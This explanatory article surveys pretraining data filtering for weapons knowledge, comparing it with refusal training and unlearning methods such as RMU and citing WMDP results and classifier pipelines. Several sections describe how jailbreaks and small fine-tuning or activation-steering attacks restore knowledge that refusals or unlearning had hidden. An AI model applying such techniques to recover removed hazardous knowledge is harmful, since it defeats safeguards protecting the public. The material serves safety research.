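# Filtering dangerous material out of AI training data, and what it does to a model's abilities and refusals

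## Why dangerous material is removed from training data

Data filtering means removing selected material from a language model's training text before the model learns from it. Developers first used it to remove obscene and abusive text. Since about 2024, developers and outside researchers have also used it to remove technical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, reasoning that a model cannot pass on what it never learned.

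A language model is a program that predicts text. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large corpus, much of it copied from the web, and every wrong prediction shifts the weights slightly. Nobody chooses which facts the model keeps. Because predicting the next word of a virology paper takes some knowledge of the subject, a model trained on many such papers tends to learn some virology.

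Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model behaves, including whether it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps a polite tone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its capabilities, "essentially indiscriminately", and post-training as the stage that brings them out in a form people can use. Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline, each paired with a refusal, until it declines similar requests.

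Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain questions, but it mostly leaves the answers in the model's weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* with Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. They trained it to refuse questions about hazardous biology, then gave it a four-option multiple-choice test on the subject. They counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so refusing did not in itself count as a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, close to guessing. After they trained the refusing model a little further on ten examples from outside the hazardous material, accuracy rose to 57.0%. Those examples could not have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge was still in its weights after refusal training.

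Attackers can often get around a model's refusals without changing its weights, by using specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. These work even on models that run on the developer's own servers, though there the developer can monitor traffic and block suspicious requests. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. A fine-tuning attack, which is further training meant to restore what the developer took out, also costs little. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, gives the intuition behind filtering, which is that a bomb-maker will get little help from a model that never learned how bombs are made, even if it answers every question.

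### Target domain, retained domain and two tests

The target domain, which many papers call the forget domain, is the subject that a filter should keep a model from learning. The retained domain is everything the model should still learn, including harmless subjects closely related to the target. For example, Rathi and Radford, whose models were too small to show real weapons knowledge, used medicine as a stand-in target and tried to retain biology.

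The boundary is harder to draw for weapons because much of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, gene therapy depends on viral vectors, which are viruses engineered to carry genes into cells, but the same techniques are also relevant to making a pathogen more dangerous. No filter can remove the knowledge that enables harm without also removing knowledge needed for legitimate work.

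The hazardous-biology test that Łucki and colleagues used comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants in those fields wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing questions on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green (general biology, which a model should keep), yellow (expert virology, reverse genetics) and red (instructions for a weapon). WMDP tests yellow knowledge because they hope that a model without it will also lack red knowledge.

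Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. While writing the test, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge. Still, a low score is more informative than a high one. A low score suggests that a model lacks facts an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't mean the model is dangerous, because building a weapon also requires putting many steps together.

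Researchers usually use MMLU to check whether a model has kept useful knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

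Blind guessing scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU. A model that falls from 64% to 31% on WMDP has therefore lost roughly five sixths of its margin over chance, although its raw score has only about halved. MMLU's subjects include virology and computer security, so a filter that works against biological weapons may well also lower a model's scores on related subjects by a few points. This will barely change the average over all 57 subjects.

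### Unlearning as the alternative

Pretraining is expensive, so a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model would rather repair it than start again. Unlearning is meant to make that repair by changing the model's weights so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model that never saw the relevant material.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the ideal exact. Take a question that nobody could settle by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

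$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone with full access to the treated weights should be no better placed to name the year than someone without it.

One of the most widely used methods is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal representation, and later layers build on it. RMU spoils that representation for the target domain. Its designers draw one random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, keep it fixed, and stretch it by a factor $c$. They then train the model on hazardous text with a loss that measures how far each token's representation $M(t)$, at one chosen layer, lies from the stretched vector:

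$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over hazardous tokens } t \text{ of } \lVert M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 .$$

Lowering this loss pushes the representations of all text in the target domain towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers can extract little from them. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, penalises change on harmless text by measuring how far each representation has moved from its place in the original model. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the harmless text gets, and only three layers of the network need to change.

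By the usual tests, RMU worked very well. On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues reduced accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On another, larger model, an automated jailbreak extracted an answer in fewer than 50 steps before RMU was applied, but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps afterwards. RMU also damaged performance in neighbouring subjects. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply, even though the overall average fell by only one point. Li and colleagues also conceded that a method that alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had designed RMU for developers who keep their weights private and can apply it just before release, and their threat model did not cover further training by outsiders.

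Further training can reverse the effect of RMU. Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU-treated Zephyr on the same ten harmless examples that had broken refusal training, and its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. They also restored the full score without training, by finding the direction in which RMU had shifted the model's representations and cancelling that shift while the model ran. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that training on ordinary web text also works, with 100 steps usually enough for a full recovery.

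Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule out the possibility that the extra training had taught the model the missing facts. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the last fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining could not have helped the model guess the ones it was tested on. For RMU and the other methods they tried, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Researchers are still trying to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes part of the problem to RMU pushing along the dominant directions in the model's representations, where later training easily reverses a change. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) abandons RMU's single random point and tries only to break the link between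 a representation and the word that should follow it.

So unlearning, at least in its best-known form, has much the same weakness as refusal training. Both leave the knowledge in the model and only make it harder to access. This is the main argument for removing dangerous material from the data before training.

### From word lists to weapons knowledge

The earliest filters targeted propensities, or tendencies to behave in some way, such as writing insults, rather than knowledge, such as how to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the EleutherAI post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that filtering works much better for knowledge, because precise facts come from a small part of the corpus, while a propensity can arise without such facts.

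Early filtering for propensities was crude. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a corpus of English web text that excluded every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities. The list was originally made to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. When Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the discarded pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, only 31% of their sample fell into groups that were largely sexual; other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list had also removed 42% of the documents in African American English, against 6.2% of those in the English associated with white Americans, and Dodge and colleagues advised against using such lists at all. Other researchers had meanwhile begun scoring whole documents. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective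 API, a tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and tried cut-offs as strict as 0.05 at every stage of training. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reported that models trained on a filtered corpus were less toxic at their worst. However, models trained on cleaner text also generalised less well and were worse at identifying toxicity, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023).

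Researchers turned to weapons knowledge after WMDP gave them a test they could discuss in public and a collection of scientific papers marked as relevant to it. Li and colleagues objected to filtering in 2024, arguing that attackers could restore the missing information by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger thought it impractical to filter such enormous corpora and rerun pretraining. Within a year, several groups had nevertheless done so on a modest scale. In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the remainder, citing the difficulty of unlearning as one reason. O'Brien and colleagues released their study of biological knowledge in open-weight models the same month, and Rathi and Radford followed in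 early 2026 with filters that work on single tokens. By then, several large developers had mentioned filters in the documents that accompany their models, though O'Brien and colleagues surveyed such statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details.

One of the two main questions in research on these filters is how much useful knowledge a model loses. The word list used to filter C4 also removed medical pages, and RMU lowered virology scores. Both results suggest that removing a dangerous subject can also remove harmless knowledge closely related to it, including knowledge that doctors, vaccine researchers and network defenders need.

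The other question is whether a model can refuse requests about a subject it doesn't know. Developers want even a model with little dangerous knowledge to recognise and decline dangerous requests, because filters miss things and a user can paste a dangerous document into the prompt and ask for help with it. But a model may need to know a dangerous subject in order to respond properly, in which case filtering out that knowledge would also weaken its refusals. Studies of toxic text gave some support for this concern. Rathi and Radford tested it with medicine as the target domain and found the opposite. Their models trained with token filtering responded better to refusal training than an unfiltered model did.

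## How dangerous documents are found and removed

Developers first define the domain they want to remove and collect labelled examples of it. A filter then scores every document in the corpus for how likely it is to belong to that domain, and deletes those that score above a threshold. Developers usually replace the deleted documents with other text, so that the filtered model trains on as many tokens as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues published an unusually full account of these steps for biological weapons, including the size of their word list, their threshold and the cost.

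### Defining the target and finding labelled examples

O'Brien and colleagues defined what their filter should remove mostly by example. When Li and colleagues released WMDP, they also released two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. One contains 24,453 papers on the topics of WMDP's biology questions, including papers that the question writers drew on. The other contains 66,360 general biology papers and excludes any that match keywords for those topics. A filter built on these collections should remove text that resembles the first and keep text that resembles the second.

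Almost all of these examples are scientific papers, but a web corpus also contains lecture transcripts, news stories and exam questions. A classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture, so O'Brien and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each dangerous paper three times, in the style of a lecture, an exam or an article. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 real web documents according to written criteria, counting borderline cases as dangerous. They have not published the criteria, which would themselves be a guide to hazardous subjects. As additional harmless examples, they used texts on law, economics, physics and hacking, which may be dangerous but is not what this filter is meant to remove.

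The resulting training set had 198,184 documents, 67,517 counted as dangerous and 130,667 as harmless. Only 15,231 of the dangerous documents were original papers from the expert-curated collection. The rest, more than three quarters, were machine-written variations or web documents labelled by Llama, so the filter inherits any mistakes those models made.

### A word list followed by a classifier

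Running a neural network over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute, so the filter starts with a word list. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to search the 15,231 dangerous papers for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then to check each term separately for relevance to biological risk. They kept the 6,178 terms for which dangerous papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences in the labelled papers. Some of these terms, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), clearly relate to biological risk, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", are common throughout biology.

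The filter keeps any document with fewer than two listed terms without checking it further. It passes the rest to a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on the 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text looks like the dangerous examples. ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Long documents are therefore more likely than short ones to be removed by mistake, because each chunk is another chance to score above the threshold.

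The models in *Deep Ignorance* went through 500 billion tokens of web text and then a shorter late stage, called annealing, with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For every million documents in the late stage, the filter worked as follows:

| | Documents |
|---|---|
| Kept after the word list alone | 906,400 |
| Escalated to the classifier | 93,600 |
| Escalated, then kept | 44,000 |
| Escalated, then removed | 49,600 |

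Without the classifier, the filter would have removed all 93,600 escalated documents, so the second stage rescued nearly half of them.

In tests on labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of the dangerous ones (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were dangerous, was 58% on the scientific papers and their rewrites, and 44% once O'Brien and colleagues added the web documents that Llama had labelled. The lower figure is partly an artefact, because Llama had labelled only documents that the word list had already flagged, so every harmless one counted as a false alarm. The dangerous test documents were all papers from the collection that the terms came from, rewrites of those papers, or web documents that the list had already caught, so the recall figure doesn't show how often the list misses dangerous text written in plainer language.

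Building the two-stage filter and applying it to both stages of training took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the roughly $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ used to train one model. About half of the filter's computation went on generating the rewritten training examples, which a developer would have to do only once. Running the classifier over the escalated part of the 500-billion-token corpus took about 0.22% as much computation as training. If escalated documents are of typical length, running it over the whole corpus would have taken about twelve times as much, or 2.6%. The word list runs on ordinary processors, and O'Brien and colleagues left its computation out of the total as negligible.

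### Other ways to score a document

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of scorer before choosing one for Anthropic's weapons filter. The one that needed the least computation used a list of names that call for extra caution. It looked for exact matches and scored each document by how densely the names occurred. This method misses text that doesn't use the listed names, and it cannot distinguish a news report from a recipe.

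After that, the method that needed the least compute was fastText, a simple classifier. It learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of adjacent words, then averages these lists over the document to classify it. It ignores almost all word order beyond those pairs, but it runs so fast that developers often use it to judge the quality of web pages. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building training corpora, attributes fastText's popularity to its speed and its good results compared with models that need much more compute. According to Chen and colleagues, running fastText takes orders of magnitude less compute than running even a small language model.

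Chen and colleagues built one classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on labelled harmful and harmless text. They also used a prompted classifier, which needs no such training. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model at the time, a written description of what counts as weapons content and asked it to flag documents that matched.

The last method, holdout loss, uses two language models and compares how well they predict a document. One is an ordinary base model. The other, which Chen and colleagues call a canary model, specialises in weapons text, either because they fine-tuned it on such text or because they put examples in its prompt. A model's loss $L(d)$ on a document $d$ is low when it predicts the document's tokens well, so the score is in effect

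$$s(d) = L_{\text{base}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d).$$

A high score means that training on weapons text helped a model predict the document, which suggests that the document contains similar material. The score uses the difference between the two losses because some text, such as a repetitive legal notice, is easy for any model to predict. Both losses are low on such text, so the difference is small.

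To compare the scorers, Chen and colleagues needed labelled documents, and they had none. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, using answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology as harmless documents and answers to WMDP questions as harmful ones. (For the harmful answers they used a version of Claude without refusal training.) They ranked the scorers by F1, a single figure that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

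$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either one is low. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers did not give the name list an F1 score because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless chose the fine-tuned classifier, partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Larger scorers need more compute. By the estimate that O'Brien and colleagues use, training a model with $N$ parameters (its weights) on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, while running a scorer with $n$ parameters over the same tokens takes about $2nD$. Scoring therefore takes about $n/(3N)$ times as many operations as training. A scorer as large as the model being trained would add about a third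 to the training compute, and one a hundredth of the size would add about 0.3%.

A scorer that needs a lot of compute can still serve as a second stage that checks only what a lighter one has flagged, as ModernBERT does in *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues tried this with the prompted classifier, but it made the filter worse. They also tried removing documents flagged by either the fine-tuned classifier or the name list. This brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the text containing those names. Their test documents were tidy answers written by Claude, which have little in common with a scanned manual or a forum thread, so a scorer that separates the answers well could still do badly on the web. Chen and colleagues also read samples of what the classifier had flagged in the real data and judged the flags correct. That is some evidence of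 good precision, but it doesn't show what the classifier missed.

### Setting the threshold

Once a classifier has scored the documents, someone must choose the score above which they are removed. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, and Chen and colleagues used 0.939. These numbers don't show which filter was stricter, because a classifier's output is seldom a true probability. One classifier may give nearly all harmless text a score below 0.001, while another gives it 0.5.

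For a given classifier, a lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the late-stage documents (4.96%). They also trained a model on data filtered with a threshold of 0.5, at which the same two-stage filter removed only 2.02% of late-stage documents.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fixed the share of text to remove rather than a cutoff score. With medicine as their stand-in target, they ranked documents by medical content and removed them from the top down until they had removed 20% of the corpus's tokens. A developer using this method knows in advance how much text the filter will remove, but not whether 20% is too much or too little. As Glarou and Jaggi point out, some medical knowledge will survive in the remaining documents, and a deeper cut will remove more of it along with more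 of everything else. Rathi and Radford instead chose the threshold with the highest F1, which weights precision and recall equally, on labelled text held back from training.

For weapons knowledge, missing a dangerous document may matter more than removing a harmless one. A harmless document is often one of many on its subject, but a dangerous one that gets through may teach the model what the filter was meant to keep out. Rathi and Radford note that models may learn from only a few mislabelled examples. They also found that a poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold to favour recall and trained the model with enough compute. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much for the same reason. So did *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. Its filter used only keywords and patterns, and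 flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The study calls this approach probably unsuitable for production models.

### Why rare targets mean many false alarms

A filter that favours recall can remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones, because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless documents. In a corpus of a million documents, 1,000 are dangerous and the filter removes 950 of them. It also removes 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 harmless documents. Only 950 of the 10,940 removed documents are dangerous, so precision is about 9%.

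In general, if a share $\pi$ of documents is dangerous, the recall is $r$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

On a test set in which half the documents are dangerous, this same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97, slightly better than the best scorer that Chen and colleagues tested. A filter can therefore have a high F1 on a balanced test even if nine out of ten documents it removes from web data are harmless. For at least half its removals to be correct when dangerous documents are this rare, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless documents.

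A first stage that uses little compute helps by making dangerous documents less rare among those the classifier sees. Suppose that a word list passes on 98% of the dangerous documents and 9% of the harmless ones. The classifier then receives 980 dangerous documents and about 89,900 harmless ones, which raises the dangerous share from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the classifier still catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it removes 931 dangerous documents and about 899 harmless ones, and precision rises to 51%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because harmless documents that contain two or more virological terms look more like dangerous ones than average web pages do, so the classifier will wrongly flag a larger share of them.

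Nobody has measured the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* filter on the corpus itself. O'Brien and colleagues say that labelling enough documents would have been too difficult and that the false positive rate is likely high. The filter removed 49,600 of every million late-stage documents. If only 0.1% of late-stage documents were dangerous, at most 1,000 of those removals could be correct. The true share of dangerous documents is probably higher, by an unknown amount, because the late stage contains many scientific papers.

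Low precision does not by itself make a filter bad. In the first illustration, the 9,990 wrongly removed documents are only 1% of the corpus, and losing a random 1% would hardly affect a model. But wrongly removed documents tend to come from the subjects closest to the target, so removing 1% of the corpus could greatly reduce what the model learns about those subjects.

### Replacing what the filter removes

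Filtering shrinks the training corpus. If a developer trained the filtered model on less text, any drop in ability might come from the smaller quantity as much as from the missing subject. Researchers therefore keep the amount of training equal when they compare filtered and unfiltered models, but they make up for the removed text in different ways.

Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents, so that the filtered set still had as many examples as the unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* replaced the documents it removed with others drawn at random from those that passed the filter. Random replacement is simple, but it changes the mix of documents. If the filter removes mainly biology papers and typical web pages take their place, the model sees less science overall, including harmless science.

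O'Brien and colleagues kept the share of scientific text roughly constant by replacing removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged for review and the classifier had then approved. These documents contain technical biology but fell below the danger threshold. Reusing them meant that the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

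All the models in the study have 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia, an earlier open model from EleutherAI. Half the late-stage text was web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than is usual at this stage so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to have a visible effect. They stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and they did not give any of the models the post-training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs.

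Three of these models are the main basis for comparison:

- The baseline trained on unfiltered text.
- The strong-filter model trained on data from which the word list alone had removed every document with two or more terms. This took out 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of late-stage documents.
- The weak-filter model had the same pretraining data as the strong-filter model, but for the late stage O'Brien and colleagues used the word list and the classifier together, which removed 4.96% of documents.

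The names refer only to the late stage, and even the "weak" filter is strict by most standards. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with other combinations, including one that used the two-stage filter throughout.

### What filters remove by mistake

Most of the late-stage documents that the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed were scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues also published random samples of what the weak filter removed, and some are plainly harmless. These include a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of English-to-French translation exercises that mention drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that the classifier made errors on translation tasks because it was trained only on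 English.

O'Brien and colleagues name non-technical discussion of the COVID pandemic as a common source of false positives among web pages. They had told Llama to leave common pandemic words such as "lockdown" off the word list, but also to lean towards labelling technical text about COVID as dangerous. The classifier may have learned from those labels to flag text about COVID in general.

Less obvious mistakes may matter more. The same samples include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients, and a model-written answer on making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues count much of this biomedical text as likely to contain the knowledge they wanted to remove. Medical students and drug developers would want a model to know the same material, so whether these removals were mistakes depends on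 how broadly one defines the knowledge to be removed.

Studies of filters for obscene and hateful text show that their errors can follow a pattern. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the list of obscenities used to filter the C4 dataset rejected about half the pages in one test corpus because they discussed sexual selection, a standard topic in evolutionary biology. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested a list of supposedly hateful terms and found that "married to" and "of white" were among its five most frequent matches.

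Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which people these filters remove from the data. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used Wikidata, an open database, to identify the people named in them. They grouped these people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, counting minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial. Then they applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed.

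| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
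| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under all five filters aimed at harmful text, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The fastText classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Pornography is part of the reason. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, though it was not among Western women's most common occupations in the unfiltered text. The filters' designers therefore intended some of these removals, but the removals still change how often women appear in the corpus and in what roles. The study covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't show what happens to text about everyone else.

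The last two filters in the table measure quality rather than harm, by comparing each page with a collection of good writing. They remove far more text, but they can't replace a safety filter. The Reddit-based filter kept 69% of toxic sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences. The harm filters also differed in which text they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so two developers who each say they have removed toxic text may have removed largely different text.

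Much of the difficulty comes from text that discusses something harmful without promoting it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) called this text "topical" and separated it from safe and toxic text. It includes news reports on violence, clinical advice on self-harm and academic work on conspiracy theories. They had GPT-4o label three million web pages, and topical pages outnumbered toxic ones in both of the filtered corpora they examined. The shares were 6.8% topical and 2.1% toxic in C4, and 10.6% and 3.9% in FineWeb, another public web corpus. In unfiltered Common Crawl, toxic pages were slightly more common, at 4.1% against 3.4%. A filter that removed pages by subject alone would lose about three useful pages in C4 for each toxic one.

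Mendu and colleagues then trained a classifier called HarmFormer to tell the categories apart. On test pages labelled by GPT-4o, it detected toxic text with a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%. It did much worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 59% and a recall of 44%. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported a hateful statement or a violent event. People also find this distinction hard at times. Two specialists who labelled 491 pages for the study agreed well but not perfectly, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

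When this approach works, it is because toxic and topical pages differ in intent. Dual-use knowledge is harder to separate by intent. For example, Mendu and colleagues class ethical hacking tutorials as topical and so worth keeping, but a filter against cyberattack knowledge might have to remove them.

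## Removing passages instead of whole documents

A document filter keeps or removes a whole page, even when the page covers several subjects. For example, one web page in Rathi and Radford's data describes a water-saving hydroponic farm and mentions in passing that its sterile conditions keep E. coli and salmonella off the vegetables. A document filter against medical knowledge has to delete the description of the farm along with the mention of bacteria, or keep both.

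Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), is an early example. Its developers had removed non-English web pages from the training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained because some English pages quoted a sentence or two of it. GPT-2 learned some basic French as a result, and users could elicit it by putting examples in the prompt. Rathi and Radford also cite later research that traced a model's outputs back to its training text and found that tokens in the same document could differ greatly in how much they influenced those outputs.

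Rathi and Radford measured how medical text is spread through FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages. By their classifier's count, about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 40% were up to one tenth medical, and 37% were more than one tenth medical. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical, so a filter set this way deletes about as much non-medical text as medical text. Most of the documents it keeps still contain some medical text.

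### Masking a passage or blanking it out

Rathi and Radford propose filtering single tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material and defined it mostly by the topics of medical exams. Their definition included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They wanted the model to keep its knowledge of everything else, including the rest of biology. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text.

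A token filter has to fit into the way a model trains. For each token $x_t$, the model calculates a probability from the tokens before it, written $x_{<t}$, and training lowers the loss, which is high when the true token had a low probability. Let $m_t$ be 0 if the filter has labelled token $t$ as medical and 1 otherwise. The filtered loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

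A medical token adds nothing to this sum, so the model isn't trained to predict it. In this method, which Rathi and Radford call loss masking, medical tokens still serve as context for predicting later tokens. Their other variant, removal, uses the same loss but also replaces every medical token in the context with a blank placeholder.

With loss masking, the harmless words after a medical passage still make sense, but learning to predict them may teach the model something about the passage. Removing the passage prevents this, but the model is then trained on text with gaps.

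Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from other fields such as physics and philosophy. A high loss on medical papers means the filter worked, and a low loss on the others means it did little damage. This measure overstates how well loss masking works, because masking acts directly on the model's predictions of medical tokens, so they also tested their largest models on medical exam questions and common health questions from the public.

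### Getting labels for single tokens

A language model can label whole documents cheaply enough to train a classifier, but how to label millions of individual tokens is less obvious. Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal representations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's representation of each token in terms of thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features are active on a recognisable kind of text, such as legal citations or the names of drugs.

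Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features. They had one Claude model describe what each feature responds to, and another decide which descriptions were medical. They threw out features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600 medical ones. Some were broad, such as "references to health and medical information", but one covered research data on a single drug, Galafold.

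They labelled the tokens in two steps:

1. A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. One feature would not be enough, because the broad ones also respond to ordinary biochemistry.
2. A token next to a medical token also counts as medical if any of the 600 features is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more labels change.

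The second step extends the label from single keywords to phrases. It is meant to label all three words of "insert the catheter", for example, and not just "catheter". Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contain visible mistakes.

Running a model as large as Gemma over a whole training corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. They labelled 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers, and sampled 8.2 million tokens, half medical and half not. The classifier needs the text on both sides of a word like "virus" to tell whether it refers to medicine or computer security. They therefore trained two small language models, one reading forwards and one reading backwards, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the models' combined internal representations.

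They compared several versions of the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall, on web pages held back for testing. A version built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used to filter documents, reached 0.812. One built on a pair of models with 122 million parameters in total, less than a third of ModernBERT-Large's size, reached 0.880. Including many medical papers in the pair's training text made almost no difference, but larger models raised the score to 0.894. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, including its mistakes, so they don't show how often the classifier correctly identifies medical text.

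For a subject like weapons design, there may be no autoencoder with suitable features. Rathi and Radford therefore also had Claude label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text around it. This mislabels many tokens, since even a medical paper is full of ordinary words. Classifiers trained on these labels, and the filters built on them, were still only slightly worse. Presumably words such as "the" appear so often in both kinds of text that the classifier learns to ignore them.

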